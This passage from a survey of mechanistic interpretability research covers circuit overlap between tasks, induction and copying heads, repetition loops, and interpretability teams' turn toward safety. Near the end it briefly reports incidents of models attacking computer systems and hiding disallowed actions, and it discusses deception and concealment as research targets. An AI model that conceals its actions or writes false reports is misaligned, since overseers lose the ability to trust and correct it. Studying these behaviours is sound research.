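The neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they can't show whether shared attention heads are specific to related tasks. An induction head or a mover head could be used in every task without appearing in these circuits. Li and Subramani also didn't test whether high reuse on one task predicts how well a model generalises to related ones.

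### Problems with the comparison

The choice of method affected the component circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. An EAP-IG circuit may therefore depend more on which components the method tends to select than on how the model does the task. Removing the RelP component circuits did little more harm than removing random components, so their small specificity gap is weak evidence that tasks depend on the same components. The contrast between components and neurons still appeared with both methods.

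In the Gemma models, a large overlap was almost unavoidable. The top 10% of Gemma 2 2B's components is 24 components, and an average of 23.7 of these per addition example were MLP blocks. The model has 26 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 24 chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 22 / 26 = 0.85. The random control is also a problem, because it is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit but can use only the few blocks outside it.

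The Llama and Qwen circuits contained more heads than the Gemma circuits and overlapped less. Of the components that appeared in either of two circuits, 45% to 49% appeared in both, compared with 83% and 88% in the two Gemma models. Much of the overlap still comes from whole MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average addition example used all 28 MLP blocks, so any MLP block in another task's circuit was bound to be shared.

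Removing this many blocks can also make a circuit look less specific than it is. A model with almost no working MLP blocks will fail at nearly everything, whichever task the experimenters used to choose which blocks to remove. If removing another task's circuit already lowers accuracy as far as it can fall, removing the task's own circuit can't lower it any more than that.

The amount removed may therefore explain part of the difference between components and neurons. A component circuit could include most of the model's MLP blocks, while the average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained about 1% of its neurons. When Li and Subramani built circuits from the top 1% of components instead of the top 10%, the addition circuit was specific in most models. When they built larger neuron circuits, from the top 30%, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8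 under RelP. A fairer test would remove sets of components and neurons that did equal damage to ordinary text prediction, then compare their effects on each task.

### What this means for shared attention heads

The results do not directly undermine the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between IOI and Colored Objects. That figure covers only attention heads, so MLP blocks can't have inflated it. The small overlap with the "greater than" circuit also suggests that the shared heads are not needed for every task.

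In Li and Subramani's comparisons too, most of the components shared between tasks were MLP blocks, while heads appeared mainly among the components that only one task used. A 50% overlap made up mostly of MLP blocks is therefore weaker evidence of a shared method than a 50% overlap among heads.

Li and Subramani's main objection still applies. Merullo and colleagues' intervention on the mover heads supports a shared algorithm, but they did not test how removing the shared heads affects a range of unrelated tasks. Many heads also perform several functions, so a head could do one thing in IOI and another in arithmetic. The most useful control would be to remove the 25 shared heads from GPT-2 Medium and compare the damage to IOI and Colored Objects with the damage to other tasks that the model does well.

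### Connections as the unit

Two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for several tasks in GPT-2 Small, measuring the overlap in components (heads and MLP blocks) and in the connections between them. The Jaccard index for components was at least about 0.25 for every pair of tasks, but the index for connections was only 0.05 to 0.15 for most unrelated pairs. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the same difference for Gemma-3-12B, where different tasks shared many more components than connections.

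Circuits made of connections can also differ between kinds of ability. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared grammar, word-meaning and arithmetic tasks in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits depended more on the operation than on the vocabulary. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" whether it was written in digits or in words, but a different circuit to spell it out without calculating it. To identify which part of an expression to calculate first, they did not use the circuit for finding the structure of a sentence, although the two tasks are formally similar.

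The result from Kisako and colleagues is evidence that some circuits are specific to their task, but their test differs from Li and Subramani's. Kisako and colleagues kept one task's connections, replaced the values of all the others with values from a prompt that had a different answer, and checked whether the model could still do another task. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model. A circuit may be unable to do a second task by itself and still contain parts that the second task needs.

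A moderate overlap between two circuits is weak evidence about whether one can do the other's task. Hanna and colleagues found a component overlap of 0.58 between the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". The category circuit recovered 61% of the model's performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on categories. The category circuit was much larger, so it was more likely to include the components needed for another task.

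### Different circuits for the same task

Low overlap between circuits for different tasks is hard to interpret if two circuits for the same task can differ just as much. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on random resamples of the same data. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Even when they measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 Small exactly, the effect varied between examples by about half its average size. Estimating the effects with gradients increased the relative variation.

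Changing the settings had an even greater effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.07 or 0.09. These extreme values depend on very few connections, since an index of 0.07 on IOI came from circuits of 6 and 9 connections that shared one. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples, and there is little reason to expect stable circuits when they don't reproduce the model's behaviour. Better estimation may make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a method whose circuits vary no more than those of EAP-IG, and often less, when the data change.

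Even circuits that reproduce the behaviour need not be unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 Small for a second IOI circuit that avoided the connections of the first. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both gave the right name every time. The two shared only 96 connections, for an index of 0.04, which is close to chance. They may still share most of their heads and blocks, because the model has only 156 of these. The search was also designed to find connections that could do the task alone, so it may have assembled a circuit that the intact model doesn't normally use.

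A circuit's score also depends on the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the score of the original IOI circuit changes when experimenters ablate connections instead of whole components. The score also rises when they use more prompts to calculate the replacement averages.

A circuit with a high score can contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition alone could not answer the box questions, and the box circuit recovered only 12% of the model's performance on addition. A circuit found on the mixture recovered 92% on addition and 70% on boxes. Most of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits, so the method had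 combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

Circuits for variants of a single task can also overlap without transferring in both directions. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to IOI or changing which box the question asked about, and tested each variant's circuit on the other variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. Overlap differed little between these groups, with median Jaccard indices of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45 respectively.

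Results were more stable for completing repeated sequences, the task that induction heads do. All nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions, in GPT-2 Small and in two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 copying circuits from five Pythia models, using sequences of rarer or more common words. Circuits for words of different frequencies had average Jaccard indices from 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from new samples of equally common words were only slightly more alike, at 0.39 to 0.80.

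The differences between these circuits had little effect on what they could do. Connections found for only one frequency group helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they helped that group. In the four larger models, connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Between 85% and 100% of the previous-token and induction parts appeared in the circuits for every group. Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a control task in which small transformers used two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

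Circuits that look different can therefore carry out the same copying computation, so counting shared connections underestimates how much they have in common. These experiments changed only the tokens or the form of the sequence, so they are good evidence that one induction mechanism serves many inputs but do not test whether unrelated tasks depend on it.

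## Practical uses of known heads and the dispute over research priority

If one induction mechanism serves many inputs, understanding it should help people who build models as well as people who study them. Researchers have tried adding a copying mechanism to a model's output layer, building induction into agents that learn from rewards, and weakening induction heads to stop models from repeating themselves. The results vary, and knowledge of induction heads contributed more to some of these efforts than to others.

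### A copying head beside the output layer

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, began with how repetitive text is. In FineWeb-Edu, a common training dataset, about 60% of tokens have already appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. They therefore added a copying head next to the output layer. Unlike an ordinary attention head, this one points at earlier positions and directly predicts the tokens it finds there:

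P(token) = (1 − λ) × P(token) from the output layer + λ × share of the copying head's attention on that token

The weight λ is c × (1 − s), where c is the probability that the output layer gives to a special "copy" token and s is the share of the copying head's attention that goes to a built-in sink. The head can attend to the sink when nothing in the context is worth copying. Suppose the text so far is "a b c a", c is 0.75 and s is 0.2, so λ is 0.6. If the output layer gives "b" a probability of 10% and the copying head puts 90% of its non-sink attention on "b", the final probability of "b" is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 58%. The models learn when and where to copy through ordinary next-token prediction alone.

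Godey and Artzi trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the copying head, which added 0.5% to the parameters and about 3% to the computation at the largest size. In the sliding-window models, each layer could attend only to the latest 256 tokens, while the hybrid models mixed such layers with ordinary ones. The table gives scores in per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, without and then with the copying head:

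| Attention | Seven standard benchmarks | Maths, code and instructions, after fine-tuning | Finding a number in a long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 62.5 → 63.1 | 24.2 → 26.4 | 49.7 → 54.8 |
| Hybrid | 62.2 → 62.6 | 24.3 → 25.5 | 58.2 → 83.6 |
| Sliding window | 61.6 → 62.5 | 18.9 → 24.0 | 14.3 → 99.4 |

The largest gains are in the sliding-window models, where the copying head is the only component that can attend directly to distant text. Among the standard benchmarks, the biggest improvement was on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage and that word often appears earlier in the text.

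The models with a copying head also developed fewer induction heads: 4 scored above 0.3 for induction on 64 random tokens repeated once, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models. The full-attention and hybrid versions with a copying head still predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The standard full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 on 1,024 random tokens repeated once, worse than the 10.8 expected from guessing evenly among all tokens.

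In the HAPAX experiment, Şahin and colleagues removed most of the reward for copying, and few induction heads formed. Few also formed when Godey and Artzi kept the reward but added another component that could copy. Induction heads therefore seem to develop because copying is useful and nothing else in a standard transformer does it as well.

The gains may not come from better copying. Predictions also improved for tokens that the model did not copy, and Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to a problem in training. A model learns from error signals that pass backwards through the output layer, which compresses a signal with one number per vocabulary token into a much shorter vector. In their 135-million-parameter models, the output layer lost more than 99% of the signal's size, while the copying head preserved up to 85% of the size of its own signal early in a text. When they stopped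 the copying head from sending error signals to the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read text as bytes, with a vocabulary of 257 symbols, did not benefit.

The copying head's design comes from pointer networks, which date from 2015, years before anyone described induction heads. Research on induction heads provided a way to measure what had changed inside the models, but it wasn't needed to invent the design.

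### Induction built into agents

*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) drew more directly on knowledge of induction heads to design a method for reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns from rewards. It builds on Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on records of other algorithms gradually learning many tasks. The trained transformer can then get better at a new task by reading its own recent history, with no change to its weights. Algorithm Distillation needs a lot of data and is sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

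Akyürek and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers learning from context develop induction heads that match several consecutive tokens, and they designed a layer with this rule built in. Zisman and colleagues later put that layer into an agent with 20 million parameters. Each of the agent's steps consists of an action, a reward and an observation. The layer compares the latest steps with earlier ones, matching either whole steps or just the observations, and attends to what followed a match. It learns only how to use the information it retrieves.

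In one test, the agent had to find an invisible target on a 9 × 9 grid. With 60 training targets and 1,000 learning records, the search for good training settings needed just over 20 attempts with the built-in layer and more than 400 without it. With only 10 training targets, neither version learned to find new targets.

In a harder test, the agent has to find a hidden key and then a hidden door. Zisman and colleagues trained on 750 × 200 × 50 = 7.5 million steps, while the original Algorithm Distillation study used about 2,048 × 2,000 × 50 = 204.8 million to reach a similar score. They therefore claim to need 27 times less data. The ratio is approximate because it assumes that every episode ran to its 50-step limit, and because the larger dataset was the one the original study used, not the smallest that would have worked. But the standard method failed to reach a comparable score on the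 smaller dataset.

The layer also worked in a 3D environment where the agent sees images. Exact matching of the images would fail if the camera turned slightly, so another network first converted each image into a 4 × 4 grid of codes, and two images matched if all 16 codes were equal. The best evidence that the matching rule causes the benefit also came from this environment. When Zisman and colleagues shuffled the layer's attention so that it pointed at the wrong steps, the expected best score was 0.51, about the same as the 0.52 without the layer. With correct matches, the scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.76. Matching longer sequences of steps made no clear difference.

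All these environments are simple and often return the agent to a situation it has already seen, which suits a rule based on repetition. Zisman and colleagues leave more complex environments to future work. Sabry and Belz found that extra training on copying did not reliably improve language models' few-shot results, so building in induction probably helps most when data are scarce and the task rewards exact matches.

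### Weakening induction heads to stop repetition

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a word or phrase. Induction heads can reinforce this, because each repetition gives them another match to copy from. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* by asking models to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families often repeated it far more times than requested.

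They used patching to find the 2% of heads that contributed most to copying, then tracked those heads' share of the total influence of all heads on the output. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose sharply during long repetitions but stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions. Their remedy divides the output of these heads by a number that grows as the model writes:

new output at step t = old output / log(t + 2)

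With natural logarithms, the heads keep about 40% of their output at step 10 and 16% at step 500. Perplexity on other kinds of text rose only from 2.21 to 2.25.

Wang, Yin and colleagues state that with this change the model followed the requested number of repetitions accurately up to 512. But in their table, the model produced an average of 118.9 repetitions when asked for 512, which suggests that the change stops the runaway repetition but makes the model stop much too early. Dividing by t instead gave an average of 186.7, and halving the heads' output throughout did not stop the runaway repetition.

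They also report that replacing the 2 in the formula with 1 controls repetition too weakly, and replacing it with 10 harms in-context learning. This is surprising, because by step 100 the versions with 1 and 10 divide the output by 4.62 and 4.70. Any large difference would have to come from the first few steps. They did not compare the remedy with weakening random heads, and the paper has been withdrawn, so it is weak evidence that the remedy works.

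Even if weakening induction heads works, it might stop only some repetition loops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Mahaut and Franzon that found two mechanisms behind repetition. In the first, the model copies patterns in the context, using a dedicated set of heads and MLP blocks that develops late in training. In the second, which appears very early in training and has no dedicated circuit, attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the model defaults to repeating itself. Weakening induction heads would presumably have little effect on this second mechanism.

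### What research teams say about priorities

These applications make models more efficient or reliable, but none detects or prevents deliberate misbehaviour. That matters because two of the best-known interpretability teams now judge their work largely by how useful it is for safety.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" over the previous year. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress by empirical results. The people who moved on include Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, who led the research on copy suppression, and Neel Nanda, who worked on the early studies of induction heads, so they know well what studying individual heads can offer.

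In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda (2025) argued for testing methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems connected to a concrete safety goal. One example was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, worked better there than complex methods. Researchers can steer a model this way without knowing which heads normally produce or use the vector.

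Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into components and describing how these interact. The team has since shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". It did so partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and because investigators need to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

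The older goal still has supporters, including at Anthropic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description of its parts that holds in every context. Such a description would need parts that do the same job in every task. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for understanding a network's own neurons and circuits may be much better than researchers had feared.

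Barez and colleagues count the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six orientations in the field. They think it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss. This doubt applies to both shared and task-specific mechanisms.

### The case for studying shared parts

The basic argument is that researchers can reuse an explanation of a shared part. Merullo and colleagues used what they had learned from the IOI task to repair GPT-2 Medium's answers in Colored Objects. When Pomerants and colleagues examined how protein models detect repeats, they could start from the known induction mechanism, so they had some idea of what to look for.

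Locating a known type of head and checking that it matters takes far less time than tracing an unknown circuit. Critics can still object that this saves less time than it appears to, since Xu found that the same type of head may matter in one model and not in another.

Knowing about a mechanism can also help researchers recognize when an impressive result has a simple explanation. Induction explained both the result on the random walks that Arditi studied and the early jump in token-loss difference. Researchers who didn't know about induction could easily have taken either as evidence of a more sophisticated ability. They still have to test the simple explanation, because a model may do something else even where copying would be enough.

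Another argument is that knowing a mechanism lets researchers predict behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. Campregher and colleagues confirmed such a prediction with their result on true statements, and Gurnee and colleagues did so by using "@@" to disrupt line breaks. Ordinary testing might have found these failures eventually, but testers would have had no particular reason to try "@@" among the vast number of possible character pairs.

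Well-understood heads are also useful for checking research methods. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in their chapters on extracting features, finding circuits and following training. If a new method can't find an induction circuit in a small model known to have one, researchers have little reason to trust it on behaviour that nobody understands. This use doesn't depend on induction heads being important in the largest models.

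### The case against, and the replies

A part that a model uses everywhere can't by itself explain what is distinctive about one behaviour. When a model writes a false report to hide a disallowed action, induction heads may well copy the file names into it, but they would do the same in an honest report. Li and Subramani's specificity tests raise the same concern. Supporters can answer that a behaviour may be distinctive because of how the model uses shared parts. Merullo and colleagues could see what was missing in the Colored Objects task only because they knew what the inhibition heads do elsewhere.

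Editing a shared part also has side effects. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn that suppressing induction heads could weaken in-context learning, and Crosbie and Shutova's ablations support this. Strengthening copy-suppression heads to make a model more truthful has a similar problem, because it suppresses true statements too. One reply is that developers who understand the mechanism at least know which side effects to test for. They could also change when the part acts instead of changing it everywhere. Godey and Artzi's copying head has a gate that does this, and developers can read its value directly at each token, although the model learns to set the gate for better predictions and not for safety.

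Another objection is that heads may be the wrong unit to study. Kissane and colleagues found that many heads seem to do several unrelated jobs, and copying may be spread too widely to assign to a few heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* cites a result from Bansal and colleagues, who removed a model's heads starting with those that copied least. The model's total copying capacity still fell almost linearly from the first removals.

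Studying neurons, which are smaller units than attention heads, doesn't settle whether a component has one job or several. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron directions in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, but acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself". This could count as one job or several, and the same question arose for L10H7. If Cammarata is right, neurons are a better starting point than many researchers assumed, but the audits don't show that attention heads are equally easy to understand.

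Turner and colleagues point out that, even with ideal units, a model's weights can contain strong connections between components that are never active together on real text, because components communicate through a residual stream with limited space. They call these connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A researcher who infers a head's role from its weights alone could therefore describe something the model never does. The best-supported accounts of shared heads already guard against this by using evidence from both weights and behaviour on ordinary text, as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7.

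The most serious objection is that the behaviours most important for safety may depend on parts that ordinary tasks don't use. If deception relied on a small set of dedicated neurons, years of work on induction would do little to help researchers find them. Defenders of shared mechanisms can reply that nobody has shown that deception works this way either. They can add that a model which deceives someone still has to retrieve facts, keep track of who knows what and avoid repeating the wrong thing, and that it probably does some of this with general-purpose parts.

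Researchers could test this by finding the components that affect whether a model conceals disallowed actions, using a model that sometimes does so. They would then remove the components that ordinary tasks also use and, in a separate test, the ones specific to concealment, choosing sets that do equal damage to ordinary text prediction. If only removing the concealment-specific components changed how often the model concealed its actions, the case for studying task-specific components first would be much stronger.
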